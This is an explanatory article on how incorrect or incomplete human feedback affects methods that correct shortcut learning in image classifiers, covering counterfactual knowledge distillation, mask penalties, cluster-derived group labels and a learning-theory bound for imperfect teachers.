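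Editing images can also show that a model doesn't rely on a suspected feature. For example, a network that estimates age might plausibly rely on glasses, but when the researchers removed them from several faces, the estimates changed only slightly and in no consistent direction. A heatmap can't provide this check, since it may highlight a feature that the model ignores.

Trying only a few edits can also mislead users. Adding make-up made the classifier more likely to label one face as smiling and less likely to label another that way, and darkening the skin had no effect on some faces. A user who stopped after the first photograph would have drawn too general a conclusion. Some edits changed more than the user intended. The edit that darkened one face's skin also made the eyes slightly larger, which may have contributed to the new prediction.

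The examples come from the researchers, who knew which biases to look for and did not test whether other people would find the same ones. They acknowledge that users may still see what they expect to see. Editing also requires someone to suspect a feature first, so it offers little help with features nobody has thought of. An automatic search for counterfactuals doesn't require this, because it looks for any change that alters the prediction. But when Kirchler and colleagues had a program add make-up automatically, it also changed the face's shape and expression, and the effect of make-up alone was no longer visible.

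## What wrong or incomplete feedback does to the correction

People overlook shortcuts, accept misleading evidence and disagree about outlines, so any real correction will include some wrong feedback. The damage depends on how developers use it. A mask in the wrong place may penalise pixels that the student never used and change nothing, whereas a wrong verdict on a counterfactual can put a mislabelled image into the training set.

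### A teacher who is wrong one time in ten

The current version of counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds only the counterfactuals that the teacher judges false, under their original labels. As a hypothetical example, suppose the teacher gets 10% of these verdicts wrong in both directions.

At first the student relies heavily on the shortcut, and 80 of every 100 counterfactuals are false. The teacher correctly rejects 72 of them and wrongly rejects 2 of the 20 true ones. The program adds the 74 rejected images, and 2 of them (about 3%) have the wrong label. After some correction, only 20 of every 100 counterfactuals are false. The same teacher correctly rejects 18 of these and wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 true ones, so 8 of the 26 added images (about 31%) have the wrong label.

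For a teacher with error rate $e$ and a share $f$ of false counterfactuals, the share of wrong labels among the added images is

$$\frac{e(1-f)}{e(1-f) + (1-e)f}$$

| False counterfactuals per 100 | Added with the right label | Added with the wrong label | Wrong labels among added images | True feedback accuracy | Measured feedback accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | 2 | 3% | 20% | 26% |
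| 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 31% | 80% | 74% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 90% | 82% |

The teacher is no more careless in the last row than in the first, but a better student produces fewer false counterfactuals to find and more true ones to misjudge.

The original images reduce the share of these errors in the training set. With four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, a round in which 20% of the counterfactuals are false adds 720 correctly labelled images and 320 mislabelled ones. When the originals are included, about 16% of the training set is mislabelled, compared with 2% after a round in which 80% of the counterfactuals are false.

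The teacher's late errors are also particularly harmful because they can teach the student the shortcut again. Once a student has learned to look for granulosa cells, the program turns a small primordial follicle into a growing one by adding cells without enlarging it. If the teacher wrongly rejects the result, the training set gains a small growing follicle labelled "primordial", the same label a classifier relying on size would give it.

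In 2023, Bender and colleagues argued that CFKD is in principle as robust to teacher errors as ordinary supervised learning, which also depends on human labels. This is partly true of that year's version, which also added the true counterfactuals to the training set. Each verdict produces one label, so if 10% of the verdicts are wrong, 10% of the images added in each round are mislabelled. The argument no longer holds for the current version. Even in 2023 the comparison favoured CFKD, because if the teacher accepted a follicle that had only grown larger, the image was added with the label "growing", which agrees with the shortcut. Ordinary labelling errors don't tend to agree with the shortcut unless the labellers use it themselves.

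The same mistakes distort feedback accuracy, which developers use to choose the best round. If the true value is $a$, the measured value is

$$e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If the teacher gets 10% of the labels wrong, a student with a true score of 80% scores 74%, and a perfect student scores only 90%. A developer who waited for a score of 95% would therefore never stop, and every extra round would add more wrong labels. The developer can still rank the rounds correctly by score as long as the teacher's error rate is constant and below 50%. A developer who knows the error rate can also recover the true score, here (0.74 − 0.1) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.8.

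Rejecting a true counterfactual does more harm than accepting a false one, because it gives the program a mislabelled image rather than only depriving it of a useful one. A pathologist who is unsure should therefore click "true". But this would inflate feedback accuracy, so a third button for doubtful cases would be better.

### Half a mask and a mask in the wrong place

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) tested six correction methods with masks of varying quality. Four of the methods penalise the student for using a marked region, with use measured by the input gradient, Grad-CAM, influence functions or contextual decomposition (CDEP). The fifth, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), instead rewards the student when its Grad-CAM heatmap matches the region the teacher marks as relevant. The sixth adds counterexamples,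 as CAIPI does.

The researchers used Decoy MNIST and a version of Fashion-MNIST with the same grey squares, each with 60,000 training images. A small convolutional network trained on labels alone reached 78.9% test accuracy on the digits and 58.3% on the clothing. Without the squares, it reached 98.8% and 89.1%.

They simulated two kinds of imperfect teacher. The *incomplete* masks covered only the top half of the correct region. The *arbitrary* masks covered a 5-by-3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the digit and the square. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on labels alone. Each value is an average over five runs.

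| Method | Digits: correct | Digits: incomplete | Digits: arbitrary | Clothing: correct | Clothing: incomplete | Clothing: arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient penalty | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Influence penalty | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
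| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete masks work nearly as well as correct ones, but their figures support this only for some methods. The gains from incomplete and correct masks are within two points of each other in four of the twelve comparisons, and two of those four involve CDEP. Counterexamples lost most of their benefit when the mask covered half the square.

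That loss occurs because the square has a single shade, so half of it reveals the class as well as all of it does. A copy with random pixels in the top half still contains the clue in the bottom half, and the original images also remain in the training set.

By the same reasoning, the input gradient penalty should have failed, because the student could have read the shade from the unmarked half. It probably worked because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so weakening a filter's response to grey pixels in the top half of a square also weakens it in the bottom half. If so, a sloppy outline may do little harm when the missed part looks like the marked part, as with a plaster of one colour, but would do more when the missed part looks different, as with the end of a chest drain.

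On the clothing images, HINT gained nothing from complete masks of the garment but 21 points from half masks. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding the right region wasn't enough to overcome the square, but this doesn't explain why half masks worked better than complete ones.

### How many corrections are enough

A teacher who marks only a few images also gives incomplete feedback. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by keeping only a random subset of the masks. All the methods improved with more masks, but a tiny fraction was enough for a substantial correction. The input gradient penalty needed only a few dozen, similar to the 50 marked images that were enough for Ross and colleagues in 2017. Counterexamples needed considerably more because each correction adds only one altered copy to a training set of 60,000.

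These students received feedback from the start of training. In practice, a teacher usually sees a student that has already learned the shortcut, so the researchers also switched the corrections on after 50 passes through the data. The input gradient penalty, the Grad-CAM penalty, HINT and the counterexamples recovered test accuracy, but CDEP and the influence penalty didn't. With the input gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before it rose, so a developer who checked too early could have abandoned a correction that worked.

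Feedback can also be incomplete because the teacher knows about only one of several shortcuts. On photographs of skin lesions, Friedrich and colleagues masked the coloured patches and tested on images without them. None of the methods improved on the 88.4% accuracy of training on labels alone. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced the share of the patch that the heatmaps highlighted from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. After correction with the input gradient penalty, the heatmaps also highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible shortcut that nobody had marked.

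A teacher who checks a correction with the kind of heatmap used in training will think it more complete than a teacher who uses another kind. On Decoy MNIST, the input gradient penalty reduced the highlighted share of the square from 23.1% to 0.0% when measured with input gradients, the heatmap used in training. After the correction, the share was still 13.3% when measured with Grad-CAM and 32.1% with LIME.

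### Does it matter what the teacher marks?

An arbitrary mask contains no useful information, so it should neither help nor harm. This was roughly true for the input gradient penalty and the counterexamples. On the digits, the input gradient penalty gained 19.9 points with correct masks and 3.3 with arbitrary ones, while counterexamples gained 20.0 points with correct masks and 0.3 with arbitrary ones. Most of the benefit of these two methods came from what the teacher marked.

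CDEP failed the test, because arbitrary masks produced 98% of its gain on the digits and two thirds of its gain on the clothing. Most of the benefit must have come from a side effect of the penalty, which perhaps made the network's responses weaker or smoother in general. Friedrich and colleagues consider it worrying for users if a method works equally well whatever feedback they give. The result also casts doubt on earlier comparisons in which CDEP did well, since none of them included arbitrary masks as a control. The knee experiment with GPT-4o-mini, whose verdict accuracy was only 0.42, also lacked this control.

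With arbitrary masks, the influence penalty had the opposite problem and reduced average accuracy to about 57% on the digits and 21% on the clothing. The researchers presume that training collapsed into random guessing, which would give 10% accuracy. The higher averages suggest that only some of the five runs collapsed or that the collapse was incomplete.

The arbitrary masks were careless but not misleading, because they never covered the digit or garment. A radiologist who marks real signs of disease as irrelevant gives misleading feedback. The earlier example with two inputs illustrates the difference. The model with weights (0.5, 3) relied on the watermark, and the model with weights (3.5, 0) relied on the causal feature. The table gives the right-reasons penalty for each model, depending on what the teacher marks.

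| Marked as irrelevant | Weights (0.5, 3) | Weights (3.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark | 7.98 | 0 |
| An input neither model uses | 0 | 0 |
| The causal feature | 0.22 | 10.86 |

An arbitrary mask favours neither model, while a misleading one strongly favours the shortcut. But a few misleading masks among many good ones do little damage here. If 10% of the masks cover the causal feature and the rest cover the watermark, the average penalty is 7.20 for the first model and 1.09 for the second, so training still favours the second. It would favour the first only if more than 43% of the masks were misleading.

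Mask errors average out in this way because the proportion of bad masks doesn't depend on how good the student is. In CFKD, the proportion of wrong feedback does depend on the student, so the same error rate becomes more harmful. The comparison of two fixed models still overstates how well the mask-based method works, since real training could also reduce the model's use of both inputs and produce a weaker classifier.

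### When the group labels come from clusters

Most tests of Group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use perfect group labels. In their April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender ran each method twice, once with true labels and once with labels produced by clustering heatmaps (SpRAy).

They used the same five datasets as the main tests of CFKD. All except the follicle dataset came in two versions, a symmetric one with the 490/10/10/490 split and an asymmetric one with a 250/250/490/10 split. In the asymmetric version, class A was divided evenly between the two values of the spurious feature, and only class B had a rare group. Each rare group had 8 images for training and 2 for validation.

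Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. This worked almost perfectly on Squares. On the symmetric smiling faces, the cluster for unsmiling people with a bold watermark contained 30 images, but only 6 belonged there. For blond hair, they could not get usable labels.

Some clusters were clear but were based on the wrong feature. A few tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped them by the bar instead of the colour of the slide. The portraits formed clusters by background colour instead of gender. A teacher who labelled such clusters could be right about every image and still not correct the shortcut based on slide colour or gender.

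The table gives average group accuracy in per cent for the five datasets whose clusters were good enough to use. In each pair, the first figure is for true labels and the second for cluster labels. CFKD has one figure because it does not use group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
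| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Cluster labels lowered accuracy in 14 of the 20 comparisons and raised it in five. Much of this could be chance, because on Squares, where the cluster labels were nearly identical to the true ones, RR-ClArC still gained 7.2 points by using them and P-ClArC lost 9.0 on the asymmetric version. Only two losses stand out from this variation, both with RR-ClArC. It lost 11.7 points on the smiling faces and 11.0 on the follicles, where the student was worse after the correction than before it.

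The follicle figures need extra caution because the study reports 660 large growing follicles in its assessment of the cluster labels but 459 in its description of the dataset.

### Wrong labels can choose the wrong student

Bad group labels can harm a correction both during training and afterwards, when the developers use the validation images to pick the best version of the student. Delzer and Bender found that this selection step was often the bigger problem.

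The clearest case is RR-ClArC's poor result on the smiling faces, where the correction had worked but the mislabelled validation images hid it. The researchers compared the 20 versions with the highest validation scores. The twelfth, also trained with the noisy labels, would have done about as well on the test images as the best version trained with true labels. On the follicles with cluster labels, the validation score predicted test accuracy so poorly that choosing a version at random would have worked about as well.

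True labels don't solve this when each rare group has only two validation images. Delzer and Bender list options for P-ClArC that allow 156 combinations (13 layers, 2 classes, 2 kinds of concept vector and 3 ways of summarising the activations). Suppose every combination produced a student that guessed on the rare groups. Each student would have a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four rare validation images correctly, so about ten of the 156 would get a perfect score on those images.

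Real students don't guess independently, but the results show the same weakness. On the asymmetric blond-hair data, the projection worked best at the sixth layer but scored highest on the validation images at the first. On the follicles, whose validation set is less extreme, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6%, but it would have scored 81.1% with a different kind of concept vector and no other changes. Group DRO and DFR have fewer settings to tune, so a poor version is less likely to be chosen by luck.

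Correct labels can also have little or no effect. In most cases, the student had already memorised the 32 images that DFR used to retrain its last layer. It classified them perfectly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. On the follicles, DFR had 372 images and the student initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, so it still had errors to learn from. This may explain why DFR did much better there. Group DRO was limited in a similar way, because the researchers applied it to the finished student instead of using it from the start of training, as is usual.

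### The counterfactual method had a better teacher

When the other methods were given true group labels, CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two. Delzer and Bender also consider it an advantage that CFKD doesn't need group labels. However, it does need verdicts from a teacher, and the teacher here was an oracle trained on data with equal numbers of images in every group.

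The researchers never made the oracle less accurate, so the comparison with cluster labels is between methods with noisy feedback and one with nearly ideal feedback. Reversing 10% of the oracle's verdicts would have been easy, and it would have tested whether the damage grows over several rounds, as expected from the arithmetic. Using a single round, as they did, offers some protection because a student with a strong shortcut produces mostly false counterfactuals at first.

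The amount of feedback differs too. CFKD used about 4,000 verdicts on a dataset of 1,000 images. It doesn't require anyone to know the spurious feature beforehand, but someone who knows it could label all 1,000 images with a quarter as many judgements and give the other methods almost perfect labels. The oracle's verdicts on the altered validation images also determined the feedback accuracy, which helped to choose the final student. The other methods had to rely on the two images in each rare group.

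The study is also not an independent check on CFKD. Bender developed the method, and both authors worked on the October 2025 paper about it. The CFKD scores on the four symmetric datasets and the follicles are identical to those in that paper, so they presumably come from the same runs. The study adds the asymmetric datasets, on which CFKD reached 91.5% for Squares, 86.6% for smiling and 87.2% for blond hair.

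The correction failed on Camelyon17, the fourth asymmetric dataset. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while DFR raised them to 81.8% and 60.5%. Delzer and Bender inspected the altered tissue images but couldn't work out what had gone wrong. The images looked plausible to them, and they lacked the expertise to tell which class each one belonged to. A teacher without training in pathology would have to guess.

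### A guarantee for imperfect teachers

For a much simpler kind of learner, there is a mathematical limit on the harm a teacher's mistakes can do. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, studied a program that learns rules from examples with yes-or-no features, such as "has stripes". The examples arrive one at a time:

1. The learner predicts the class of the new example and shows an earlier example of that class as its explanation.
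2. If the prediction is right, the teacher says nothing.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the right class and names a feature that the new example has and the earlier one lacks.

If the learner calls a zebra a horse and shows a horse it has seen before, the teacher answers "zebra" and "stripes". The learner then adds "no stripes" to its rule for that kind of horse.

The guarantee assumes that the examples fall into $m$ hidden groups, each within a single class, and that any two groups from different classes have a feature that separates them. With a perfect teacher, an earlier algorithm makes at most about $m^2$ wrong predictions, however many features there are. Dasgupta and Sabato proved that no algorithm can improve on the order of magnitude of this bound.

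They then allowed up to $k$ *exceptions*, examples whose class doesn't fit their group. When an exception is involved, the teacher may name a feature that doesn't separate the groups. At most $s$ exceptions can lead the teacher to name the same wrong feature against the same group. The teacher must also name the same feature whenever the same two groups come up, and the learner must be given upper limits for $m$, $k$ and $s$ in advance.

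Giving each exception its own group can greatly increase the number of wrong predictions, which grows with the square of the number of groups. Suppose every example belongs to class A except one, which has none of the $d$ available features. Each group in class A then needs a feature that all its members have and the exception lacks. If, for each feature, some example in class A has only that feature, these $d$ examples must all be in different groups, so a single exception turns one group into at least $d+1$.

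The new algorithm waits for repeated evidence instead. It changes a rule only after the teacher has named the same feature more than $s$ times, because at least one of those answers must then come from an ordinary example. It also deletes rules that collect too many conditions or too many stray features, since only a rule that began with an exception can do so. The number of wrong predictions is then at most

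$$(m+k)\big((s+1)(m-1)+k+2\big)$$

With five groups and no exceptions, the limit is 5 × 6 = 30. With ten exceptions, no two of which point to the same wrong feature, it is 15 × 20 = 300. If all ten can point to the same wrong feature, it rises to 15 × 56 = 840. These worst-case limits hold even when an adversary chooses the order of the examples. Dasgupta and Sabato also prove a limit for random examples with a fixed fraction of exceptions, and it doesn't depend on the number of features either.

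The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, which have no list of yes-or-no features and don't store their rules separately. A hospital also wouldn't know $k$ or $s$ for its radiologists. But the role of $s$ is still informative, because the limit is higher when mistakes agree with one another, and experts' mistakes about images may well agree. A doctor who mistakes a chest drain for a sign of a collapsed lung will probably do so on every X-ray that shows one, and colleagues with the same training may do the same.

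Waiting for repeated evidence could also help CFKD. Suppose two teachers, each wrong 10% of the time, judge every counterfactual, and the program adds only those that both reject. If 20 of every 100 counterfactuals are false, both teachers reject an average of 16.2 of the false ones and 0.8 of the true ones. Wrong labels then make up 5% of the added images, compared with 31% with one teacher, but the process needs twice as many verdicts and loses a tenth of the useful images. These figures assume that the teachers make their mistakes independently. If both misjudge the same blurred follicles, the second verdict doesn't prevent the error.
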